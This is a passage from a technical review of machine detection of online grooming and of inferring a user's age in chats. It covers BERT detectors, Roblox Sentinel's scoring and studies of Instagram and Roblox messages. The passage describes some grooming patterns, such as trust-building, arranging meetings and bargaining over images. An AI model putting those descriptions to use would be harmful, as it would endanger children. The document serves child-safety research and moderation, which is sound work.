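To reward early alarms as well as correct ones, the team used a measure called latency-weighted F1. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are:

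F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Each alarm in a grooming chat then receives a penalty according to its warning latency l:

penalty(l) = −1 + 2 / (1 + exp(−p × (l − 1)))

An alarm after the first message has a penalty of 0, and the penalty approaches 1 as the alarm comes later. The constant p sets how fast it grows. The usual practice is to choose p so that the penalty is 0.5 at the median chat length, but for these grooming chats that would be 1,055 messages, which Vogt's team considered far too late. They used the labelled ChatCoder2 chats instead, where the offender had typically sent about 20 grooming messages by message 90. A penalty of 0.5 at message 90 gives p ≈ 0.0123. The final score is

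latency-weighted F1 = F1 × speed, where speed = 1 − median penalty

With this p, the penalty is about 0.10 for an alarm at message 18 and about 0.84 for one at message 200. The team tested three sizes of BERT, including one small enough for a phone, and averaged three training runs for each.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Speed | Latency-weighted F1 | Median latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 54 messages |
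| BERT-base | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 18 messages |
| MobileBERT | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 44 messages |

BERT-large scored below the smaller BERT-base mainly because one of its three runs performed poorly. Requiring more positive windows raised precision and lowered recall and speed, as expected. For BERT-base and MobileBERT, however, the combined score barely changed across settings from three to seven.

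The precision of 0.82 and the latency of 18 messages come from different tests. Vogt's team measured latency on complete grooming chats, but measured precision and recall on short segments because PANC has no complete harmless chats. The table therefore does not show how often the detector would raise a false alarm in a harmless conversation of a thousand messages.

A median latency of 18 messages is also surprisingly short, given that offenders took about 90 messages to send 20 that annotators labelled as grooming. The detector may be responding to faint signs of grooming or to other features that mark a chat as coming from Perverted-Justice.

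Chehbouni's team later measured how a stricter alarm threshold affects detection on the same data. Their simpler system fed BERT's output into a standard statistical classifier. The ordinary version had a recall of 0.95 and flagged 7% of harmless segments. When the team raised the threshold so that it flagged only 1%, recall fell to 0.83 and speed fell from 0.83 to 0.69. A second version, which trained on users' own devices to protect their privacy, initially flagged 3% of harmless segments. Its recall fell less under the stricter threshold, from 0.85 to 0.78. The team chose the thresholds on the test data, so performance would probably drop somewhat more in practice.

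### Labels for every turn

In *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (March 2025), An, Ryu and colleagues at POSTECH, a South Korean university, traced some of the detector's errors to its training labels. Vogt's team had labelled every segment of a grooming chat as grooming, including segments that contained only small talk. An's team used ChatCoder2's message labels instead. They counted a turn as risky if the annotators had marked it as grooming or approach, and as harmless if it only exchanged personal information or fitted no category. (An's team has no connection to the grooming review *Toward Integrated Solutions*, whose lead author is also called An.)

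They trained a RoBERTa model to classify the latest turn using up to 50 earlier turns as context. They then trained it to decide when to raise an alarm through reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to earn rewards. An alarm on a risky turn adds the speed score for that point in the chat, which is close to 1 at the start and falls towards 0. An alarm on a harmless turn subtracts that score. If the chat ends without an alarm, the reward is 1 for a normal chat and -1 for a grooming chat.

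An's team could use only chats with message labels, which left 77 grooming chats for training and 69 for testing. The test also included PANC's 11,733 normal segments, which the team treated as complete chats. They retrained Vogt's detector for comparison and scored all results in two ways. The chat-level measure counts any alarm in a grooming chat as correct, while the turn-level measure counts only alarms on risky turns as correct. The counts in this table are calculated from the published rates.

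| Detector | False alarms in 11,733 normal chats | Grooming chats flagged, of 69 | Flagged on a risky turn | Chat-level precision | Turn-level precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-tier BERT-base | 252 | 69 | 15 | 0.215 | 0.047 |
| Turn-trained model | 40 | 69 | 22 | 0.633 | 0.202 |
| The same with speed-control reward | 56 | 68 | 59 | 0.548 | 0.475 |

Vogt's BERT-base detector had a precision of 0.82 in 2021 and only 0.047 here, although it flags harmless chats no more often than before. Its 2021 results imply about 300 false alarms on the 11,733 normal segments, and the retrained copy produced about 252 on the same segments. But in 2021 the detector also raised about 1,370 correct alarms, because the test contained 1,426 grooming segments. Here it raised only 69. This change in the class ratio accounts for the part of the fall from 0.82 to about 0.22. An's team also ran a smaller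 test with ten normal chats for each grooming chat, and its results imply a chat-level precision of about 0.86, close to the 2021 figure. Grooming would be rarer on a real service than in any of these tests.

The scoring rule accounts for the rest of the fall, from 0.22 to 0.047. Only 15 of the 69 alarms in grooming chats came on a risky turn. Nearly half came on turns that fitted no category, and 29% came during exchanges of personal information. The older detector still has a turn-level recall of 1.000 because a badly timed alarm lowers precision but does not count as a missed chat.

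Whether those alarms were mistakes depends on their purpose. If evidence accumulates over a conversation, the total may cross the threshold on a turn that is harmless in itself. A child-protection team would want an alarm during the trust-building phase, but a moderator who opens the chat at that point may find nothing to justify stepping in. The turn-level measure suits a system that interrupts conversations, and the chat-level measure suits one that flags them for closer attention.

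The simpler model, trained on turn labels without reinforcement learning, does better on the chat-level measure, with a latency-weighted F1 of 0.489 against 0.401 for the version trained with the reward. It raises fewer false alarms, misses no grooming chat and detects grooming sooner. On the turn-level measure, the version with the reward scores higher, at 0.365 against 0.211. Reinforcement learning mainly taught the model to wait for a risky turn. Most of the reduction in false alarms had already come from training on turn labels. When An's team instead gave every turn the label of its whole chat, the same model flagged more than half of all test chats.

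### The problem of length

In this test the grooming chats average about 2,050 turns and the normal ones 36. A detector that checks after every turn therefore gets about 57 times as many chances to raise an alarm in an average grooming chat. If it raises alarms purely at random, with probability q at each turn, the chance of at least one alarm in n turns is

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 0.2%, this gives 98% for a grooming chat of average length and 7% for a normal one. A system that ignores the text would therefore look like a fairly good detector. The 98% is somewhat inflated because a few very long chats raise the average. At 1,055 turns, the median length of PANC's complete grooming chats, it falls to 88%.

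The perfect recall of all the older detectors in An's test is therefore weak evidence of skill. A fairer comparison gives the random alarm the same false-positive rate as BERT-base, about 2.1% of normal chats, by setting q = 0.06%. It would then catch 71% of average-length grooming chats, while BERT-base caught all of them. So BERT-base does better than chance, but by much less than a recall of 1.000 suggests. Speed distinguishes detectors from chance more clearly. At that setting, half of the random alarms in a long chat would come after more than 1,150 turns, whereas Vogt's detectors typically reacted within 18 to 54 messages. No random alarm could react that early and still leave most normal chats unflagged.

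This problem arises when a test compares complete grooming chats with fragments of other chats. It affects Vogt's own precision and recall much less, because the segments there are closer in length, averaging 64 messages for grooming and 36 for normal chats.

Repeated checking matters even more for harmless users, because the detector's 2.1% false-positive rate applies to only 36 turns. If every further stretch of 36 turns carried the same independent risk, the detector would flag about 17% of harmless 300-turn conversations and 71% of harmless 2,050-turn conversations. For An's model with the speed-control reward, which flagged about 0.5% of normal chats, the figures would be 4% and 24%.

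These rough projections probably overstate how many conversations would trigger a false alarm. The stretches of a real conversation resemble each other, so false alarms would probably concentrate on certain pairs of people, such as couples who often talk about sex. Nobody can measure the true figure without long harmless chats. The lack of such chats is especially serious for AI roleplay, where adults may write romantic fiction for hundreds of turns. Reporting false alarms per thousand turns would at least make tests comparable. By that measure, BERT-base raised about 0.6 and An's rewarded model about 0.13.

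### Adding up guesses about age

In *Enhanced Online Grooming detection employing Context Determination and Message-Level Analysis*, Street, Ihianle and colleagues (2025) at Nottingham Trent University trained models to guess from a single message whether an adult or a child wrote it. They discarded guesses close to fifty-fifty, counted the remaining adult and child guesses for each speaker, and tested whether an imbalance that large could easily arise by chance. The system flagged a chat if one speaker was clearly classified as an adult and the other clearly as a child.

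Guesses from single messages were weak evidence, right only 61% to 67% of the time on grooming chats from PAN12, depending on the model. Added up over whole transcripts, guesses of this kind became strong evidence. They identified 1,106 of 1,172 grooming chats, with only 26 false alarms among 10,336 other chats, an F1 of 0.96. With slightly different settings, requiring stronger statistical evidence for each speaker's age cut false alarms from 27 to 7 but raised the number of missed chats from 65 to 154.

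The result is weaker evidence that the models can detect age. The "children" were adult decoys, so the models learned how volunteers imitate a child. In every grooming chat, the adult pursued and the supposed child responded, and a model could use that difference without detecting age. The training and test chats probably overlap too, because Street's team trained on the full Perverted-Justice archive and tested on PAN12, which contains about 80% of an earlier version of that archive. The system also classifies finished transcripts, and discarding up to 30% of messages would delay a classification in a live chat.

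### Large language models

Scores on PAN12 are already almost perfect. *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone* fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, one of Meta's smallest language models, to identify the offenders in PAN12, and reached an F1 of 0.99. Two earlier systems had scored 0.98, one of them built on Llama 2 in 2023. The study also found that grooming chats were harder to tell from harmless ones when their tone was negative than when it was positive. It classified whole conversations after they had ended, so its F1 doesn't measure how early the model could give a warning. A model could also reach such a score partly by recognising the source of a chat, and there is no way to tell from a PAN12 score how much this contributed.

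Performance was far lower on more recent chats from a live platform. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) tested several language models on 1,967 English conversations from the gaming platform, 287 of which researchers had labelled unsafe. The best overall was gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, given a few worked examples in its instructions. It caught 71% of the unsafe conversations, but only 32% of the conversations it flagged were unsafe, which implies that it flagged about a quarter of the safe ones. Llama 4, without examples, caught 82% of the unsafe conversations, but only 17% of those it flagged were unsafe. Flagging every conversation would have given 15%.

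The comparison with PAN12 is not exact, because "unsafe" covered more than grooming and the researchers prompted these models without training them on Roblox chats. Neither gpt-oss-120B nor Llama 4 is among the strongest models of late 2026. But some of their errors resemble those made on the archived chats. The models missed some grooming conversations that took the form of trust-building, and the models in Bihani's study made their largest errors on severe passages, many of which had no explicit language.

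## Evidence from young people's real messages

The archived decoy chats contain no children, and the harmless chats that accompany them come mostly from strangers. Real messages from young people avoid both problems. Researchers have collected some from Instagram users who donated their conversations, and others by recording public games on Roblox, which is popular with children. Roblox also runs a detector on its live chat and has published the method.

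### Conversations that Instagram users donated

Razi, Alsoubai and colleagues (2023), in *Sliding into My DMs*, collected private Instagram conversations from 150 people aged 13 to 21. According to Drexel University's *Sliding Out of My DMs*, the donors had all had conversations that made them feel sexually uncomfortable or unsafe, and they contributed more than 5 million messages. The donors labelled the data themselves and marked 326 of 15,547 conversations (2.1%) as sexually risky, or about two per donor.

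The recipient of a message knows things an outside annotator has to guess, such as whether the sender was a boyfriend or a stranger, and whether a joke was welcome. Private messages also include ordinary talk with friends and partners, so a classifier has to distinguish unwanted advances from flirting that both people enjoy.

Labels based on children's discomfort may miss grooming. An offender who gains a child's trust may leave the child feeling comfortable for weeks, with no reason to mark those messages. The labels are probably most complete for obvious, unwelcome advances and least complete for the slow build-up that a conversation-level classifier is meant to catch.

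The team compared several kinds of model. The best models on whole conversations were a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and a convolutional neural network, which looks for short patterns anywhere in a text. Both reached an AUC of 0.88. The neural network also did best on single messages, with an AUC of 0.85.

AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful example higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC of 0.88 means the classifier ranks the harmful conversation above the harmless one in 88% of such pairs.

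AUC does not depend on the base rate, so a classifier with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. If the scores of risky and safe conversations follow two bell curves of equal width, and an operator sets the threshold to catch 80% of the risky ones, a classifier with an AUC of 0.88 would flag about 21% of the safe ones. In the donated collection, that would mean about 260 correct alarms and 3,100 false ones, a precision of roughly 8%. With an AUC of 0.85, it would flag about 27% of the safe conversations, adding about 900 false alarms.

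### Why 0.88 and 0.85 are hard to compare

The two scores show that single messages carry a good deal of information, though not necessarily that a per-message filter does almost as well as a conversation-level classifier. Many of the conversations that upset these donors presumably contained at least one message that was objectionable by itself, as we would expect if many offenders are as direct as the largest group in Powell's police cases.

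But one score is for ranking conversations and the other is for ranking messages, and a filter that ranks messages well can still rank conversations badly. The donated conversations average more than 320 messages. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in 96% of harmless conversations of that length. A fair comparison would give each conversation the score of its most suspicious message, then check how well those scores rank the same conversations.

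Labels on single messages may also make the filter look better than it is. People asked to point out risky messages tend to choose the ones where the problem is visible, so the friendly messages before them are labelled safe. Recognising the build-up then doesn't improve a classifier's score. Neither kind of AUC measures how early a warning would come.

There were also only 326 risky conversations. Even if the team had tested on every conversation, chance alone could move an AUC of 0.88 by about 0.02 in either direction. With a fifth of the data as the test set, the margin would be about 0.05. A difference of 0.03 is therefore weak evidence.

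Razi's team found that age, gender, the type of relationship between the speakers, and counts of words in certain categories contributed most to detection. This fits the point by Sabadin's team that whether a message is harmful can depend on who sends it, even when the words are the same. A classifier that also receives facts about the speakers uses more than the message's text, even if it reads one message at a time.

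*Getting Meta* (Ali, Razi and colleagues, 2023), a related study of young people's Instagram messages, had a similar result. It found that metadata, such as a conversation's length, best predicted whether the conversation was risky, while language and media were better for distinguishing types of risk. Length may partly reflect how well people know each other, since people usually write far more to friends than to strangers.

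An operator of AI roleplay has only some of this information. It often knows the relationship between user and character from the character's profile, but the profile is the same for a user of 15 and a user of 40. The user's age would help most, and the operator usually has to estimate it.

### How Roblox Sentinel works

Roblox users send about 6.1 billion chat messages a day. At that volume, a filter that wrongly flagged one in every million harmless messages would raise about 6,000 false alarms daily. Roblox filters individual messages, and since late 2024 it has also run Sentinel, which looks for patterns across many messages from one user. The company described Sentinel in *Open Sourcing Roblox Sentinel* (2025) and released the code.

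Sentinel starts with two collections of examples, one harmful and one harmless. The harmful collection holds about 13,000 examples from conversations in which human moderators had found clear evidence of child endangerment. The harmless collection comes from users with a long record of good behaviour and gives the system examples of the platform's slang. A language model converts every example into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.

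The system then collects one user's recent messages and converts each one the same way. According to the documentation for Roblox's *Sentinel*, a message's score is the ratio between its similarity to the harmful examples and its similarity to the harmless ones. If the comparison is inconclusive, the message scores 0. In the company's example, a greeting resembles the harmless collection, and a question about where another player is from resembles the harmful one. Asking that question once does not send a user to human review, but continuing in the same direction does.

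To combine the scores, Sentinel by default uses skewness, a measure of how lopsided a set of numbers is. The standard formula is

skewness = average of ((x − m) / d)³

where x is the score of each message, m is the mean score and d is the standard deviation, the typical distance from the mean. Cubing makes a few large deviations count far more than many small ones, and it keeps their sign. The table applies the formula to three invented users who have each sent 20 messages.

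| User | Message scores | Mean | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 messages at 0, 2 at 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.67 |
| B | 10 messages at 0, 10 at 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| C | 2 messages at 0, 18 at 0.5 | 0.45 | −2.67 |

Users A and B have the same mean score, so a system that averaged the scores could not distinguish them. User A's scores have a standard deviation of 0.15. Each of the 18 ordinary messages is a third of a standard deviation below the mean, which gives about −0.04 when cubed. Each of the two odd messages is three standard deviations above the mean, which gives 27. The cubes add up to about 53.3, and dividing by the 20 messages gives 2.67. For user B, half the messages are exactly one standard deviation above the mean and half are exactly one below, so the cubes sum to zero.

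Skewness also does not rise just because someone writes a lot. If user A sent ten times as many messages in the same proportions, the skewness would still be 2.67. Roblox gives this as a reason for using skewness, since very active users would otherwise look more dangerous than quiet ones.

The formula also has weaknesses. A user with one odd message among 200 has a skewness of 14, far above user A's, although a single message is much weaker evidence. The skewness is also the same whether the odd messages score 0.5 or 0.1, as long as the others score 0. Roblox says one message is not enough for a flag, so the live system presumably applies another condition.

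User C, most of whose messages resemble the harmful examples, gets the lowest skewness of the three. This may matter little on Roblox, because other filters have many chances to catch someone who is openly abusive. In AI roleplay it would be a serious fault, because sexual messages are rare when a story starts to drift and then become the norm. Over a window of 20 messages, skewness would be 2.67 with two sexual messages, 0 with ten, and negative with more than ten. The documentation offers other ways to combine scores, including the mean of the three highest, which gives 0.5 for user C, 0.33 for user A and 0.1 for user B. That order is more sensible for detecting drift.

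Skewness also ignores the order of the messages. A user gets the same result whether their two odd messages came first or last, so skewness detects rare outliers rather than drift itself. The running sum described earlier does depend on order. Sentinel scores each user's messages separately, so a child's reply that gives an age does not affect the score of the adult who asked.

It is also unclear how far back Sentinel looks. TechSpot quotes a Roblox executive as saying that grooming behaviour appears "over a very long period of time", but according to ROOST, an organisation that distributes open-source safety tools, Sentinel works on a rolling window of recent messages. An offender who spaced his approaches far enough apart would have few of them in the window at once.

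Sentinel passes candidate conversations to trained analysts, many of them former CIA or FBI agents, who read them and investigate. It does not block messages or close accounts by itself. The analysts' decisions also supply new examples for the two collections. Because analysts review the candidates, Sentinel can favour recall over precision, which its documentation describes as its purpose. However, the analysts must read private conversations, most of which may be harmless.

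### What the company's figures measure

In the first half of 2025, Sentinel helped Roblox make about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. The company said that 35% of the cases it detected came from this proactive approach, and that it detected many of these before anyone could file an abuse report. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Roblox on Screen Time and Social Media* (2026) summarises a letter in which Roblox gave a British parliamentary committee about the same share for grooming cases.

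These figures show that a system that adds up weak signals can find real candidates on live chat, which tests on archived chats could not establish. But the 35% is a share of detected cases, so it isn't recall, which would also count the cases nobody detected. Suppose there were 1,000 grooming cases and Roblox detected 100 of them, 35 through Sentinel. Roblox could truthfully report 35%, but Sentinel's recall would be 3.5%.

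The 1,200 reports are also a small part of what Roblox sends to NCMEC. Roblox sent 65,381 reports in 2025, according to PocketGamer.biz's *US Senate to investigate Roblox over child safety concerns*. If those were spread evenly over the year, Sentinel contributed to less than 4% of the reports in the first half. The "cases" in the 35% figure must therefore be a narrower group than all of Roblox's reports.

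A report is a suspicion, and its reliability depends on how the company checked it. Amazon sent NCMEC more than a million reports of suspected abuse material in 2025 and later found through human review that 99.6% were false positives, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026). Reports based on Sentinel should be much more reliable, because analysts investigate before Roblox files a report. Still, NCMEC criticised the reporting of eight companies, including Roblox, though Roblox (2026) disagreed that its reports had significant quality problems.

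Roblox's account of Sentinel doesn't include the system's precision, recall or false-positive rate, or the number of users it flagged for review. Precision should be the easiest of these to supply, because analysts already review the flagged cases and the company could count how many they upheld. Recall would take more work, since analysts would also have to review a random sample of users whom Sentinel had not flagged, and grooming is so rare that the sample would need to be very large. Version 2.0 of the software includes a testing tool that other platforms can use to calculate all three rates on their own labelled data.

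In August 2026, US senators Hawley and Durbin (2026) demanded that Roblox disclose how many reports it had received in each of the previous three years about the sexual exploitation or abuse of users under 18. Those figures would help show how much Sentinel adds to what users report, but not how many cases both Sentinel and users missed.

### What got past Roblox's chat filter

*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, published in May 2026, tested language models on Roblox chat to find out what the platform's own filter was missing. The researchers recorded the chat window of four popular games for 336 hours during 2024 and 2025 and used software to convert the video into text. Two of the games, Brookhaven RP and Berry Avenue RP, have "RP" (roleplay) in their names. The recordings yielded about 2.04 million messages from 105,214 users, on servers for players aged 9 and over or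 13 and over.

Roblox filters messages before they appear, so the recordings contain what players saw. About 4.3% of the lines had at least one masked word or phrase. The researchers could study what the filter let through, but they could not calculate its recall because they could not see how much harmful text it had hidden.

The researchers divided the chat into blocks of 50 lines and had gpt-oss-120B, the best model they had tested, sort the blocks by how unsafe they seemed. They then read samples of the blocks it had confidently labelled unsafe, continuing in each category until they found no new patterns. Of the 440 blocks they judged, 322 (73%) were unsafe. This is well above the model's 32% precision in the earlier test, mainly because that test counted even a slight suspicion as a flag.

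| Category | Blocks the model flagged | Confirmed among those read |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 1,425 | 32 of 40 |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,350 | 51 of 60 |
| Grooming | 1,255 | 54 of 80 |
| Sexual content | 1,231 | 39 of 80 |
| Threats and violence | 923 | 49 of 60 |

The researchers also found smaller amounts of hate speech, talk of self-harm and requests for personal information. The counts are only a rough guide to how common each problem is. One block can belong to several categories, and the paper gives two different totals for the flagged blocks, 5,208 and 7,254. The model also missed more than a quarter of the unsafe conversations in the earlier test, so the true numbers may be higher.

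The model was least reliable on sexual content, where more than half of the blocks the researchers read were false alarms. This may be partly because the model was instructed to treat any talk of being gay or lesbian as clearly unsafe, which would flag many harmless conversations.

Several of the grooming examples support judging messages together. In one, a player tells another that they would like to see them, the two exchange details about where they are, and the first player suggests meeting that day. The researchers note that these messages are not harmful separately but together could put a child in danger. In another example, a request for an expensive virtual item turns into bargaining over intimate pictures.

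The evaluation also describes sexual exchanges that begin as roleplay and gradually become more explicit. Some include simulated sexual contact or long storylines on adult themes. The researchers conclude that these exchanges are hard for a live filter to detect because they develop over many messages and rely on what the players have already implied. Of the field studies, this one is the closest to sexualized drift in AI roleplay, and it took place on servers open to children.

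However, this is only a description, and the researchers do not report how many sexual exchanges developed gradually and how many were explicit from the start. Their blocks are also too short to show very slow drift. A server in these games holds between 15 and 48 players who share one chat window, so a 50-line block may contain only a few messages from any one pair. A story that took 180 messages to turn sexual would be spread over at least four blocks, and probably many more.

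The players' ages are also uncertain. A server's age setting is a minimum, and the researchers could only infer from the chat that some players seemed to be children. Treating any sexual roleplay as unsafe is reasonable on a platform full of children, but it means the evaluation did not test whether a detector can combine sexual content with age cues, which a detector on a service for adults would need to do.

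The researchers also did not test Sentinel, which works in the background and flags suspicious users for analysts. A harmful conversation that stayed visible may therefore still have led to an investigation. The researchers' criticism applies to the filter that masks messages as players write them.

They found that a small number of users accounted for most of the masked messages, and they recommend judging conversations and users instead of isolated messages. Because reading every conversation in full would take too much computing at this scale, they suggest reserving a slower model with a longer memory for users the filter has already caught several times. That would save a lot of computing but miss an offender who stays friendly and never triggers the filter. Sentinel is better suited to that case because it collects weak signals from everyone.

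The researchers also criticise studies that rely on volunteers, because people who donate their chats may differ from those who don't. The Instagram donors had all had bad experiences and were willing to let researchers read about them. Young people whose experiences were more shameful or more recent may have stayed away. The donors marked 2.1% of their conversations as risky, but that figure is not an estimate for teenagers in general, and a classifier trained on these conversations may perform poorly on the kinds of cases that nobody donated. Recording public servers avoids this problem but leaves out private ones, where an offender might prefer to continue a conversation.

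## Experiments on inferring from dialogue that a user is a minor

A service that asks for a date of birth has to trust the answer, and reviewers in the app reviews analysed in *Age Matters* (2026) repeatedly complain that minors enter false ones. An operator can instead infer age from users' behaviour, which in a chat is mostly writing. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) distinguishes this method from checking documents and from measuring a face or voice.

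Researchers tried to identify minors from their online messages long before large language models existed. *Predicting Age and Gender in Online Social Networks* (2011) used 1.5 million posts from the Belgian network Netlog, and *Detecting age in online chat* reports 86% accuracy in separating teenagers' conversations from adults'. The Netlog study noted that teenage chat language changes so quickly that its classifiers would need constant retraining. *TextAge* (2024) still attributed poor results to a lack of suitable data. Large language models can also use details people mention about their lives, such as a timetable or a rent payment, which become outdated more slowly than slang.

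### A test without stated ages

Zhang and colleagues tested their system for detecting minors on 8,328 synthetic dialogues in Chinese. They generated 4,338 from anonymised posts by people seeking psychological help, and 3,990 from the topics of 24 school textbooks and 15 adult courses or examinations.

The adult dialogues are hard negatives. Some feature young adults whose worries resemble a teenager's in topic and tone. Others feature university students or people preparing for professional exams, who use much of the same vocabulary as school pupils. A system that reacts to the word "exam" would wrongly flag many of them as minors.

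The speaker's age or stage of life is explicit in the 5,830 training dialogues and 833 development dialogues, but never in the 1,665 test dialogues. The speaker is a minor in 833 of the test dialogues and an adult in the other 832, and none of the test scenarios appear in the training or development sets. The test set therefore measures whether a system that has seen only explicit cases can tell minors from adults when age is not explicit.

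The labels are not based on real people of known age. In the study dialogues, the label follows from the curriculum, so a model could do well just by recognising which topics are taught in school, a cue that roleplay conversations rarely contain. The published scores combine study dialogues with personal ones, so it is hard to tell how much this cue helped.

### How the system reaches a verdict

The system first decides whether to infer age, since guessing the age of everyone who mentions school would be intrusive. It proceeds only if the request concerns the age, school stage or minor-related risk of someone in the conversation. On 192 separate test requests, revising the description of when to infer age raised recall from 72% to 86%, while precision stayed at about 82%. The system would still skip about one warranted check in seven, and later steps cannot recover those cases. An operator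 of AI roleplay could use a simpler rule, such as checking whenever a story turns romantic.

In the next step, speaker binding, the system discards cues about other people, memories of school, quoted material and anything the AI has guessed about the user. For example, a chatbot's remark that the user must have homework is not evidence that the user has any.

Each remaining cue must be a short quotation that the system can locate in the dialogue. This makes it harder for the model to invent evidence and lets a human reviewer check the verdict quickly. The system also retrieves up to three similar training dialogues for comparison, but it must not treat facts from them as facts about the user.

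The system then lists the cues for and against the user being a minor, resolves conflicts by giving priority to the strongest, and returns a label with a confidence score. A single call to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an inexpensive Google model, performs most of these steps. During development, the team used a second model, DeepSeek-V3, to analyze the system's errors and propose changes to its instructions. The team kept 11 of the 25 proposed changes, accepting a change only if it improved at least one measure without lowering F1 or causing certain other failures.

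### Results and ablations

The team compared the system with the same Gemini model prompted directly, with Chinese-RoBERTa (a smaller language model trained for the task), and with Aegis, a guard model retrained to recognise minors. They also tested versions of the system with one part removed (ablations). The counts in this table are calculated from the published averages over three runs.

| System | F1 | Minors missed, of 833 | Adults flagged, of 832 |
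|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.920 | 80 | 52 |
| Gemini prompted directly | 0.856 | 98 | 149 |
| Aegis with the system's added steps | 0.785 | 227 | 103 |
| Aegis alone | 0.664 | 393 | 51 |
| Chinese-RoBERTa | 0.654 | 303 | 256 |
| Full system without contextual support | 0.894 | 64 | 118 |
| Full system without the quotation rule | 0.900 | 116 | 43 |

The direct prompt given to Gemini already covered speaker binding and conflicting evidence, so the comparison measures the effect of the extra structure. Most of the gain came from fewer false flags, with the share of adults wrongly flagged falling from 18% to 6%. Chinese-RoBERTa did much worse, perhaps because it learned to rely on stated ages and the test contained none. The full system's precision was 94%, but half the people in the test were minors, and precision would be lower on a service with few minors.

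Removing contextual support (similar training dialogues, timing information and some task rules) raised recall from 90% to 92% but lowered precision from 94% to 87%. Every version still read the complete dialogue. Without the support, the system missed 16 fewer minors and flagged 66 more adults. The extra material seems to help the system recognise adults who merely sound young, but the team removed all of it at once and cannot say which part matters most.

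Dropping the quotation rule had the opposite effect, with the system flagging slightly fewer adults but missing 36 more minors. This is surprising, since one might expect a detector to be more cautious when it has to give evidence. Zhang's team suggests that collecting quotations helps the model retain cues that are weak individually or scattered across turns. That would fit the case for adding up weak evidence, but the experiment did not include a version that read one message at a time, so it does not show how much worse a per-message filter would do than a system that reads the whole dialogue.

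### How much human readers can tell

Fifty non-expert adults aged 20 to 30 judged 40 of the test dialogues, including many that the team had deliberately chosen to be difficult. They averaged 72.6% correct, compared with about 50% for guessing. Their accuracy was 83.4% on the ten easy dialogues, 80.8% on ten adversarial ones, 65.7% on fifteen hard ones and 54.8% on five boundary cases.

The readers did much better as a group than their individual average of 72.6%. Their majority vote was right on 33 of 38 dialogues (87%), excluding two ties. Many of the individual mistakes must therefore have come from the readers rather than from a lack of evidence in the text. A detector that combined the same evidence more consistently could beat the typical reader.

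The boundary cases suggest a firmer limit. If a dialogue fits a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old equally well, even a better model cannot tell which one wrote it, and any detector that must choose will often be wrong. The 54.8% is only a rough estimate of how hard these cases are because it comes from five dialogues, and the readers' errors may partly reflect unrealistic synthetic text. A longer conversation could also supply the missing cue, so the limit for a 20-turn dialogue may not apply to a 300-turn one.

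On the same 40 dialogues, the system's three runs got 24, 31 and 26 right, an average of 67.5%. That is below the average reader's score, although the system was right on 92% of the full test set. The three runs scored almost the same on the full set, so runs with similar overall scores can still differ widely on difficult cases. Zhang's team advises against using the system's verdict alone for high-stakes automatic action and recommends human review and a way to appeal. Human review would help most if several people read each case, given how often single readers were wrong.

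### Which cues deserve the most weight

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, ranked age cues to find Reddit posts by teenagers aged 13 to 17 about companion chatbots. Their ranking differs from the Zhang team's mainly in how it treats school.

| Strength | Namvarpour and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | A stated age or minor status | A school task the user is doing now, or a settled adult responsibility |
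| Supporting | School, parents, teachers, exams, friends of the same age | No separate level |
| Weak | Slang, informal language, emotional tone, internet culture | Emotion, dependence, family conflict, writing style |

GPT-4o mini applied the first ranking to the posts. In a check of 1,000 posts, its precision was 95.4% and its recall 74.0%. These rates imply that about 310 posts were labelled as teenage, and that the model missed about 80 of them and wrongly included about 11 others. Nobody verified the authors' ages, so the figures measure agreement about the age a post suggests.

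The same team's earlier study, *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), used a stricter rule. The model gave each clue a certainty score from 1 to 5 and ignored anything below 4. That suits research, where wrongly including an adult contaminates the data, while missing a teenager does little harm. A safety filter with the same cutoff would probably miss all three age cues in the running example.

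Both rankings treat writing style as weak evidence, and a small experiment shows why. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six language models three short exam answers about happiness, handwritten by people aged 17, 28 and 45, and asked them to match each answer to an age and gender. The 17-year-old had written formally and the 45-year-old casually. Three of the models did no better than guessing. Claude Fable 5 identified the teenager's answer in 33 of 36 attempts, but DeepSeek V4 did so in only 4 of 42. When the models estimated the teenager's age without options to choose from, even the best came within three years of 17 in only a third of attempts.

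Lee's three texts show that models can mistake formality for maturity, but not how often, since there are only three and Lee chose them because they contradict the stereotype. Roleplay may encourage this mistake, because users of any age often write in the style of a novel. Adding one sentence to remind the model that writers adapt to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%, but made no detectable difference to the three weakest models.

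Lee also found that for five of the six models, stated confidence had no relation to accuracy or was higher when the model was wrong. In Zhang's test, by contrast, the confidence scores were good at ranking minors above adults, with an average precision of 0.957, where a random ranking would give about 0.5. The dialogues in that test contained facts about the speaker's life, while Lee's texts offered few clues besides style. An operator should therefore check whether a model's confidence predicts its accuracy on conversations like the operator's own before using it to choose cases for review.

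### From noticing a cue to acting on it

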